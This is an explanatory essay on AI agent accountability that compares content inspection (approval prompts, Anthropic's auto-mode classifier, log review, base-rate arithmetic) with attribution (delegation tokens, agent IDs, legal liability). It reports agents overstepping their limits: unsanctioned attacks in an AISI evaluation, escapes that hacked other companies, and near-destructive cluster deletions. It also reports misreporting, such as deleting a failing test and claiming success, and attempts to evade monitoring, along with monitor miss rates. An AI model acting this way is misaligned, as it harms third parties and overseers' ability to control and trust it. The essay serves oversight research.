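# Inspecting what AI agents do versus tracing who answers for them

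## What do inspection and attribution mean for an agent's actions?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, with little or no human direction of each step. An agent may book a flight, pay an invoice, send email or write and run code, whereas a chatbot only returns text to the user. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree in *Visibility into AI Agents*. A language model with a browser, a goal and a long time to pursue it has much more agency than an image classifier. They warn that, with no person in the loop, an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices.

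Several parties stand around an agent. The developer is the firm that trains the model the agent runs on. The operator sets the agent running and configures what it may do. The principal is the legal person, human or company, on whose behalf the agent acts, and the counterparty is whoever the agent deals with. One person can be both operator and principal, like a householder who runs an agent to do her own shopping. A travel company that runs agents for its customers is an operator with many principals. (Computer scientists use "principal" more loosely, for any source of a request, programs included. In the legal sense a program cannot be one.)

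Anyone who deploys or deals with an agent wants assurance, meaning justified confidence that its actions are acceptable or that someone will put right the harm they do. The two broad ways to get it are inspection and attribution. Inspection means judging an agent's actions by their content, before or after they take effect. A monitor, either a person or another program, reads what the agent is doing and flags or blocks what looks wrong. Attribution means linking an action to a particular agent, and that agent to a particular legal person.

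Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare attribution to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers. One part they describe is identity binding, which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. Another is the agent ID, a record attached to one running agent that describes the agent and, in some designs, identifies who is responsible for it. The record has to be specific to the running agent because many users can run the same model at once, with different tools and instructions, so the model's name reveals little about who is responsible. The linked identity need not be public, and access could be limited to authorised parties, for instance when someone brings legal action.

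### The same requests as a paid test or a crime

Suppose an agent sends a few thousand requests to an online shop's server. It lists the server's open ports (the numbered entry points through which programs connect), tries common default passwords on the administrator's login page, and types fragments of database code into the search box to see whether the database will run them. In one case, the paid test, the shop has hired a security firm to look for weaknesses, and the firm runs the agent. In the other, the break-in, a stranger runs the same agent with the same instructions, hoping to copy the customer list. The server could receive exactly the same bytes in both cases. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems*, a textbook chapter, counts hired testers among the "adversaries" that a system must withstand, which is reasonable if we consider only what reaches the server.

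The law separates the two cases by facts outside the requests. Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Section 17 defines access as unauthorised when the person is not entitled to control it and lacks consent from anyone who is. The appearance of the requests is not part of this test, and a monitor that reads only the traffic cannot observe whether anyone consented or what the person knew.

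Inspecting the content of an agent's actions is still useful. No ordinary test involves deleting the shop's order records or posting its customers' card numbers on a public site, so a monitor can stop an agent that does either without knowing who sent it. Inspection is weak against probing but much stronger against the destructive acts that might follow.

Knowing who sent an agent does not settle whether its actions were authorised either, as a case from Iowa shows. In 2019 the state's Judicial Branch had hired two security professionals, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, to test its defences, including those of its courthouses. At the Dallas County Courthouse they set off an alarm and showed the deputies their authorisation papers. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), the matter seemed resolved until the sheriff arrived, insisted that only he could authorise such work in the building,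 and had them charged with felony burglary. Krebs on Security's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) adds that one contact listed on their letter did not answer the phone, while another said he did not believe they had permission for physical intrusions. The men spent nearly 24 hours in custody. Prosecutors reduced the charges and eventually dropped them, and the county later agreed to a $600,000 settlement. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the two men say the settlement confirms that their work was "authorized, professional, and performed in the public interest".

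Nobody in that courthouse doubted who the two men were or who had hired them, but they disagreed about whether the client had the power to consent. The online shop could have the same problem if it rents its server from a hosting company that hasn't agreed to any test. To be useful in such cases, attribution has to identify a person and then trace that person's permission to someone entitled to give it.

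An agent can also exceed the permission it was given. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This suggests a third version of the shop example, the stray test, in which the security firm's agent has permission to probe the shop's server but also probes a neighbouring company's. The firm may not know this is happening. Since the section 1 offence requires knowledge, the neighbour's complaint would probably have to be civil.

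### Four conceptions of accountability

Which of these methods makes an agent "accountable" depends on what the word means. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four meanings in current research and practice. The table applies each to the break-in at the point where the intruder has already copied the customer list.

| Conception | What accountability rests on | What the shop has after the theft |
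|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Operators or the public can observe what agents do | A record of the theft, with no name attached |
| Reputation | Agents carry a lasting public identity and a track record | A way to warn others about that agent |
| Prevention | Constraints, walled-off environments and permissions block harmful actions | Nothing, because the block failed |
| Attribution | A path runs, under legal process, from the harmful action to a definite legal person | Someone to sue |

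He and colleagues argue that where an agent's action has legal consequences (they list fraud, tortious harm and breach of contract), only attribution carries legal force. They write that one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". They also argue that damaging a reputation compensates nobody, and that no preventive system catches everything, so somebody needs to answer for the harms that get through. They call the other three conceptions valuable and complementary, and limit their thesis to actions with legal consequences. The four authors work for organisations behind China's national identity system for agents, which hides an agent's owner from everyone except a legal authority. They therefore have a stake in the case for attribution, though their argument can be judged separately from that interest.

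The categories are less separate than they look in a table. He and colleagues cite *Visibility into AI Agents* for the transparency conception, but that paper assesses agent identifiers, which are part of attribution, as well as real-time monitoring and activity logs.

They define attribution-based accountability as a "reliable, due-process-gated path" from an agent's action to a definite legal principal. Reliable means that the path works when someone lawfully invokes it. Due-process-gated means that people can't use it whenever they like. Definite means that it ends at one specific person instead of a probable match. A definite principal can still be the wrong person, such as a straw principal, a real person registered as responsible for an agent that someone else controls.

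The path has two links, and each needs its own evidence:

1. From action to agent. The agent attaches proof to its request, such as a cryptographic signature that only its own secret key could produce, and the service that receives the request keeps the record.
2. From agent to principal. Some institution has verified a legal identity and recorded which agent's key belongs to it.

A legal proceeding connects the signature on an agent's action to a person in a register. The shop needs both, because it can't identify the signer without the register or tell which registered person to contact without the signature.

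If the shop's server accepted only signed requests, its log would show which agent had probed it, and a court could have the register opened. But a public website takes requests from anyone, and an intruder has good reason not to sign. He and colleagues concede that harms outside the signed interactions can be tied to an agent only through conventional evidence. The security firm in the paid test would presumably sign willingly. The first link in the chain, from request to agent, is therefore most likely to hold in cases where nobody needs it, unless services begin to turn unsigned agents away.

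### What a remedy requires

The claim about legal force depends on a few ideas from liability law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue, usually for money. Torts are separate from crimes, which the state prosecutes to punish the offender, but a single act, such as a break-in, can be both.

To prove negligence, the most common tort, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the damage. In the stray test, the neighbouring company might argue that a careful firm would have limited the addresses its agent could reach.

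Under strict liability, whoever carries on an activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The traditional examples are keeping wild animals and blasting with explosives.

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong because of their relationship. Typically, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The doctrine fits AI agents awkwardly because it requires a wrong by the employee, and a program can't commit one because it is not a legal person.

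Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a firm, typically a bank, to verify who its customers are before serving them. They don't determine who pays for harm, but they can supply the second link in the chain, because if an agent spends from a bank account, the bank already knows whose account it is.

Attribution does not guarantee a legal remedy, though He and colleagues mark it as the only one of the four sufficient for one. A name gives the shop a defendant, but the shop must still prove that the defendant is liable. The defendant must also not be judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too hard to reach to pay. Disputes from 2026 show that liability can remain unclear even when the developers are known. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke containment and hacked other companies, Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer in the law.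 By September OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

It is safer to call attribution necessary than sufficient, but it is not always necessary for making a victim whole. Chan, Wei and colleagues propose rollbacks, mechanisms that void or undo an agent's actions. Similarly, a bank can restore a customer's money by reversing a fraudulent payment, even if no one finds the thief.

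A larger difficulty with the comparison is that its result depends on the question asked. He and colleagues ask which conception suffices for a legal remedy, which favors attribution almost by definition, because a lawsuit needs a defendant. It remains open which conception would leave the fewest people harmed. A prompt payment comes close to undoing a financial loss, but it can't make copied medical records secret again, and the patients would much rather a monitor had blocked the agent's request. Attribution can help people in that position only in advance, by deterring whoever would have run the agent, so how much it helps depends on how effective that deterrence is.

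### Locks and police

Computer security has argued over this trade for more than twenty years. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, observed in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004) that most houses are easy to break into and that people live with it. Security in ordinary life, on Lampson's account, rests on value, locks and punishment. A burglar weighs the gain against the risk of punishment, which is the cost of the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. With G for the gain, C for the cost of punishment and p for its probability, crime stops paying when

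G < p × C.

If, to use invented figures, the shop's customer list would fetch $20,000 and the intruder regards a conviction as equivalent to losing $500,000, any chance of conviction above 4% should deter a calculating thief. Attribution raises that chance. Locks also matter, but mainly to keep out casual intruders. Safe deposit boxes are nearly perfect locks, but people put very little in them because they are expensive and a nuisance to visit. Lampson concluded that real-world security "depends more on police than on locks", and that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention.

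Lampson made an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and no police or courts can punish the attacker, so avoiding mistakes matters more. The same reasoning holds wherever an agent's operator is out of reach. When p is near zero, no level of C deters an attacker, so the defender has to rely on locks again.

On the internet, p is low because culprits are hard to find. In a later essay, *Usable Security: How to Get It*, Lampson (2009) proposed communicating only with parties one can punish. Users would keep what they care about on a "green" machine that accepts input only from accountable sources, and browse freely on a "red" one they could wipe. Access rules could then be quite permissive, because misbehaviour could be dealt with afterwards. Besides identifying the culprit, Lampson mentioned undoing the action, which he called the financial system's main tool, and bonds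 posted in anonymous cash.

Privacy researchers had been moving in the same direction. In *Information Accountability*, Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues (2008) argued that attempts to stop information escaping were failing and that rules should instead govern how it is used. They imagine Alice, the mother of a chronically ill child, who reads about the illness online and then loses a job offer because a background check flagged her as a likely health expense. The harm lies more in the employer's decision than in any disclosure of what she read. Their model is the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets credit bureaus collect information widely but restricts how anyone may use it and penalises breaches. They also anticipated the complaint about transparency that He and colleagues make, writing that "visibility alone does not guarantee compliance".

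These writers contrasted preventing a violation with dealing with it afterwards. Identity and content matter at both stages, so this history does not divide neatly into inspection and attribution. An access-control system, the standard way to prevent violations in computing, begins by checking who sent the request. Accountability after the fact requires someone to establish that a rule was broken. The system Weitzner and colleagues sketch does this with logs of how data was used, a shared language for stating rules, and software that checks the logs against the rules. This is inspection after the event, and attribution is the next step of identifying whom the finding concerns.

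A clear advantage of late inspection is that more of the facts are available. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a doctor who needs the records of another practice's patient in an emergency. No access rule can verify the emergency in advance, but the system can let the doctor in, log her ID and stated reason, and leave auditors to look for abuse. The paid test is similar, because a monitor can't see the contract in the traffic, but someone can easily produce it a week later. Late inspection works well when the wrong reader would only glance at a record, but much less well when an action can't be undone.

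Feigenbaum and colleagues also doubt that punishment requires identifying the violator. On the definition they favour, an entity is accountable to a policy if any violation carries some positive probability that the entity is, or could be, punished. Punishment means ending up worse off than if the violation and everything it caused had never happened. A thief who sells a stolen book for $5,000 and pays a $3,000 fine has not been punished on this definition, because he is still $2,000 ahead. Some penalties work automatically, without anyone learning who broke the rules. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, anyone who misstates what the item is worth to them does worse on average. For agents, a deposit that the operator forfeits on a breach could work in a similar way. This weakens the case for identification as a deterrent. It weakens He and colleagues' argument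 about redress less, because a penalty can leave the culprit worse off without compensating the victim. The definition also sets a very low bar, since even a one-in-a-million chance of punishment would satisfy it. Whether the threat changes anyone's behaviour therefore still depends on Lampson's multiplication of the chance of punishment by its size.

That multiplication assumes that someone does the calculation before acting. In the break-in, the intruder can do it, and the agent is only a tool. In the stray test, nobody decided to attack the neighbouring company, and the agent has no money to lose and cannot go to jail. The penalty can influence only the people who built, configured and ran the agent, and only beforehand, when they were deciding how tightly to restrict it and how closely to monitor it. For this purpose, a thin identity that ties the AI's action to a human is enough. Whether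 an AI could have a thicker identity, as a lasting unit that can itself be sanctioned, is a separate question.

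## How does inspection work, and what does it miss?

An operator can have a person approve each of an agent's actions before it happens, have a program screen actions as the agent attempts them, and have people or programs read the logs afterwards. What these checks can find depends on how much of the agent's activity the checker can see. Chan and colleagues point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the firm that serves an agent to users can generally see all of its outputs, whereas the provider of a tool or website sees only the part that concerns its own service. In the shop example, the security firm could read the agent's instructions and every command it issued, but the shop's server receives only the requests.

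### Asking a person first

Most of the measured evidence comes from coding agents, and much of it from Claude Code, an Anthropic product that writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. By default, Claude Code originally showed the user each command that could change something and waited for approval. This lets the user see the exact command and stop it before it has any effect. But it demands attention, because a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

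Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if 99% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. Testing whether users read the prompts requires inserting a command they should refuse.

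Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more prompts.

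Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in a practice environment where a deleted file would not hurt them, and people guarding their own company's database would presumably check more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss because the stakes were just as low at the start of the session, though boredom with paid work may explain some of it.

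When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, though, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that users read plans. Approval probably works better for a few large decisions than for a stream of small ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Over the same period, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the rise in interruptions is weak evidence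 that users are watching for harm.

Human involvement also declines as tasks become more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls (single uses of a software tool, such as running a command or sending a message) in the simplest tasks, but only 67% in the most complex. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. If that is roughly right, an operator could ask a person to approve only about 8 actions in every 1,000, leaving far more attention for each. However, Anthropic made the estimate by using a language model to classify calls from limited context, and the operator would need a program to pick out the 8.

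### Having a program screen each action

In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace approval prompts with such a program, which it calls auto mode. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file. Commands that could do damage go to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed command but none of the agent's explanations, so that it evaluates the action rather than the agent's justification for it.

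The classifier works in two passes. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it blocks, the second pass reasons through the same material in writing and may reverse the decision. When both passes block a command, the agent receives the refusal and the reason, and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in the user. The classifier requires some extra computation and occasionally refuses a legitimate command.

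In one case at Anthropic, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units into which a computing cluster divides its work. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A user who had been clicking "approve" for several hours might well have let them through.

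A monitor of this kind has a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and a false negative rate, which is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured the false negative rate on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside.

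The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the real oversteps. With the second pass added, only 0.4% of harmless calls were blocked, but misses rose to 17%. On the artificial data thefts, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The second pass removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through roughly two and a half to three times as many harmful actions. The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

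The classifier did far better than people in the August experiment, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers had refused just 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116, so it seems that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers stack several safeguards so that one may catch what another lets through. This common strategy works best when the safeguards fail on different cases.

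Other tests give very different numbers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks against the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios where the user's permission was deliberately ambiguous. A different monitor, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, missed 19% of known violations when checking another model, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German-language summary of AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

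The tests may have used different versions of auto mode, but the choice of cases probably explains most of the gap between 7% and 81%. A plainly destructive command is much easier to judge than one whose acceptability depends on what someone meant. Operators therefore learn very little from a miss rate without a description of the test cases. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, which seems fair given this gap.

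Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and the sample includes only flagged sessions, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

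### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It catches 90 harmful actions and misses 10, but it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Of its roughly 5,090 alarms, 90 are real, or about 1.8%.

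In general, let h be the share of actions that are harmful, s the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless actions it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is

s × h / (s × h + f × (1 − h)).

The table changes one thing at a time from the starting case, then uses Anthropic's measured error rates with the same invented figure of 100 harmful actions per million.

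| Case | Alarms | Real alarms | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5,090 | 90 (1.8%) | 10 |
| Monitor catches 99% of harmful actions | 5,100 | 99 (1.9%) | 1 |
| Monitor wrongly flags only 0.05% | 590 | 90 (15%) | 10 |
| Only 10 actions are harmful | 5,010 | 9 (0.2%) | 1 |
| 10,000 actions are harmful | 13,950 | 9,000 (65%) | 1,000 |
| Anthropic's first pass alone | 85,080 | 93 (0.1%) | 7 |
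| Anthropic's two passes together | 4,080 | 83 (2.0%) | 17 |

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% prevents nine more harmful actions but hardly changes how likely an alarm is to be correct. Cutting the false positive rate improves that likelihood much more, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one. Anthropic's second pass cuts the false positive rate but misses ten more harmful actions.

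Whether a 2% hit rate is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends two minutes on each of the 5,090 alarms, the work takes about 170 hours, or roughly a month of one employee's time. The employee will dismiss about 55 false alarms for every real one and will probably tire as the testers did. If an alarm only makes a coding agent try another route, 5,000 false alarms in a million actions are a minor nuisance, but they matter more if each one makes a shop turn away an honest customer.

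The true share of harmful actions is hard to know and varies with the kind of harm. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them, and attempts to evade monitoring at a similar rate. If 2% of cases were harmful, 79% of the alarms from the monitor in the starting case would be correct. The alarms are therefore fairly trustworthy for common misconduct but mostly wrong for rare misconduct, which may include the catastrophic kind.

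Zhang counted sessions, though, and a session may contain hundreds of actions. With a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 200 screened actions would have a 55% chance of at least one mistaken refusal if the errors were independent. At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a refusal of any kind. Sessions there may be shorter, or the errors may cluster in a few of them. Either way, an operator can't convert a per-action rate into a per-session rate without data from real use.

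### Reading the logs afterwards

A reviewer who reads the log of a finished session can see the whole sequence of actions and often how it turned out. This takes storage and reading time, and it reduces the privacy of whoever appears in the logs. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, describes such a system for OpenAI's internal coding agents. A language model reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's written reasoning, assigns a severity level and sends suspicious cases to staff. That is fast for an audit, but an agent can email a confidential file in a second, so the harm may be done before the review starts.

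The whole sequence of actions matters because some harms can't be seen in any single action. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens and interviews a company's job applicants and decides whom to hire. Each rejection might look reasonable to a person approving it. A bias against some group of applicants would appear only across hundreds of decisions, so a yearly review of the logs could find it, but approving each decision or monitoring the agent in real time would not.

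Reviewers still have to check what the agent did against what it reported. In one session that Zhang describes, an agent that was asked to update a set of software tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. A reviewer who read only the closing summary would have missed the deletion.

The volume of logs makes the base-rate problem worse. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. A general monitor that wrongly flagged 0.4% of those transcripts would have produced about 1.9 million false alarms. A search this large is feasible only if investigators know fairly specifically what they are looking for.

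Day-to-day review has no such advantage, and people now read very little of what the programs flag. According to ai-monitor's summary of the AISI letter, some 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring there flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people looked at about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The summary gives no period for these counts. If 1.8% of the flagged transcripts were real problems, as in the starting case above, there would be about 1,800 real problems, and a random sample of 50 transcripts would include about one. Staff presumably find more by starting with the cases the program ranks as most serious, but they then depend on its ranking as well as its flags.

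Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes oversight of its agents among three things the company now measures publicly, and says that outside evaluators will monitor the figures. That would help, since almost every number about Anthropic's monitoring so far comes from Anthropic itself. Outsiders sometimes notice what internal review misses. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI learned of its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only when Hugging Face reported it. Operators also can't assume that today's catch rates will last, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

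### Inspection duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires parts of this, but only for "high-risk" systems. That category depends mainly on how a system is used, and it covers AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps run critical infrastructure. The hiring agent would fall under it, but most coding and shopping agents would not.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. For an agent, this is usually the operator. The deployer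 must monitor how the system performs, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

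Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The testers' record suggests this restraint is sensible, since a company could easily employ someone who approves everything, which would achieve almost nothing. It also suggests that a regulator might test whether oversight is effective by planting a few actions that the overseer ought to refuse and counting the refusals.

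### What an action does not reveal

Better monitors and fresher reviewers would reduce all of these errors, but they couldn't eliminate the ones that arise when authorised and unauthorised requests look identical. A rule based only on the requests has to treat the paid test and the break-in alike. Suppose that 70% of such probes are paid tests. Blocking them all is wrong 70% of the time, and allowing them all is wrong 30% of the time, which is the lowest error rate such a rule can achieve. More generally, if a share q of identical-looking actions is authorised, even a very capable monitor can't get its error rate below the smaller of q and 1 − q without further information.

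Developers run into this limit even though they see much more than the shop does. When Anthropic grouped nearly a million tool calls by apparent risk, the riskiest groups included calls in which agents built hidden ways to steal access credentials. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests of the agent, but it cannot be certain.

The limit also shows in the classifier's mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program). The agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history, and the classifier allowed it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

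Extra context can solve part of the problem. Anthropic later told the classifier where an upload would land, because sending code to the team's private store is routine but sending it to a public one is a leak. The security firm could similarly prevent the stray test by giving its monitor a list of the addresses that the contract covers. The monitor could then block every request to the neighbouring company without judging whether the request looked hostile.

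That list is useful because the firm wrote it honestly, but the intruder could write one too and put the shop's address at the top. Auto mode checks for signs that the user agreed to an action, and in the break-in the user has agreed to every action. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions likewise counted only harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Most of the evidence on approval and automated screening is therefore about protecting users from their own agents, and much less of it is about protecting other people from the users. To tell the paid test from the break-in, a monitor would need proof of the shop's consent and a way to check that this particular agent belongs to the firm the shop hired.

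## How can an agent's action be tied to an accountable person?

Most of the technology for tying an agent's action to an accountable person is older than AI agents. When a traveler lets a calendar service read her flight bookings, the airline issues the service a token, a small signed file that grants limited access without revealing her password and that she can cancel later. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending the standards behind this arrangement, OAuth 2.0 for permissions and OpenID Connect for logins. A website could then verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted it the permissions it needs.

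### One request, from the security firm to the shop

In the paid test, the security firm is both operator and principal, and one of its testers acts on its behalf. The firm's agent signs with a private key that it never shares, and anyone with the linked public key can check a signature but can't forge one. The table follows one request from the agent to the shop's server. It combines South and colleagues' tokens with the signed and stored requests that He and colleagues describe.

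| What happens | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| An identity provider checks who the tester is | A particular person passed the check | That she controls the agent, or could pay for any harm |
| She signs a delegation that lets the agent probe the shop's server on Monday | She gave the agent this authority | That the authority was hers to give |
| She registers the agent's public key | The key belongs to an agent she has accepted as hers | That nobody has stolen the private key |
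| The agent signs its request | Someone with the private key sent exactly this request | Why the agent sent it, and whether it is harmful |
| The shop's server checks the signatures and the limits | The request was within the limits when it arrived | That the limits were sensible |
| The server stores the request with its signatures | The shop can show a court what it received | What the agent did elsewhere |
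| The tester revokes the delegation | The agent's authority ended at a known time | That every server has noticed |

For the shop, the most important gap is that a valid delegation doesn't show that the shop agreed to the test. The tester's signature proves that the firm sent the agent, but an intruder could sign an equally valid delegation for his own agent, and the server would verify that too. Neither the tester nor the intruder can grant permission to probe the shop's server. The shop therefore has to add something of its own, such as a signed permission that identifies the firm's key, and its server has to check for that permission before letting the agent in. South and colleagues mostly discuss users who give an agent access to their own calendars, files or accounts, where the problem is much smaller because the service already knows who may grant access.

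Once the shop has signed such a permission, its server can distinguish the paid test from the break-in. The probes are still identical, but only the firm's agent can produce a signature that matches the permission. This wouldn't settle a dispute like the one in Iowa, since a signature can't show that the employee who signed for the shop had the authority to do so.

The strength of the identity check also matters. South and colleagues would accept a link to an email account, a company login or a more robust digital identity. An email account proves only that someone controls a mailbox, which may be enough for a restaurant booking but would give the shop little to use in court. Even a strict check can lead to a straw principal. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues point out that identity binding could extend beyond one person to the managers who review the agent's actions,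 the company that employs its user, or an insurer that has accepted some of the responsibility. The shop would probably care more about the company and its insurer than about the tester, who is unlikely to be able to pay for a serious breach.

### Limits that a server can enforce

The usefulness of a delegation depends on the limits it sets. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which specifies what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which specifies the files, addresses and tools it may use. "Test the shop's defences" is a task, and the shop's web address is a resource. Conventional software can enforce a list of resources without judgement, because it can block any request to an address outside the list. Open-ended tasks are much harder to write as rules.

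They therefore recommend using resource limits as the foundation and having a language model help write them. In their example, a user tells an agent that it may read and change the folders for a project called Alpha but not financial folders. The model turns this into a list of allowed and forbidden folders, which the user reviews before it takes effect. Even if someone later tricks the agent, it can't open a folder that the list forbids.

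South and colleagues warn that users may miss mistakes in the translation, especially in long lists, and that an attacker may trick the model into writing a wider permission than the user wanted. They also note that the list goes out of date as new folders appear. The poor record of Anthropic's paid testers suggests that the worry about careless review is justified, although a user would review only one list per task.

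Putting the limits in a signed token also lets the services an agent visits read them. An operator who restricts the agent only through its instructions, or by blocking some of its tools, doesn't tell those services about the restriction. In the stray test, the neighbouring company's server could read that the firm's delegation covers only the shop, and refuse the request. Even if it didn't check, it would have a record that led to the firm.

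Readable limits on an agent's authority could also affect who is legally responsible for its acts. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider believed she had authorised, even if she hadn't. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances. A counterparty that could have read the limits but didn't will probably find it harder to argue that its belief was reasonable.

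Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. Suppose the firm's agent may read a few customer records, to prove that they are exposed, and may also upload its reports to the firm. The agent could then upload the customer records, even though each request is within its limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent research, describes Bounded Agents, a system that records the session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Somebody still has to decide which combinations to prohibit, and the check begins to resemble inspecting what the agent does.

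### What an agent ID adds

A delegation shows who sent an agent, but the shop may also want to know what kind of agent it is. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID with two parts. The identifier is a unique string that refers to a single running instance of an AI system. The attributes can include any useful information about that instance, such as its safety test results, past incidents, instructions or the other agents it has started. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

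By "instance" they mean roughly one chat session with one user. Regenerating a response creates a new instance, and they acknowledge that the basic definition ignores memory. The definition fits chatbots fairly well. But an agent that works for the same company for six months and carries memory between sessions seems more like one instance than hundreds, and a new ID for each session would split its record across many IDs.

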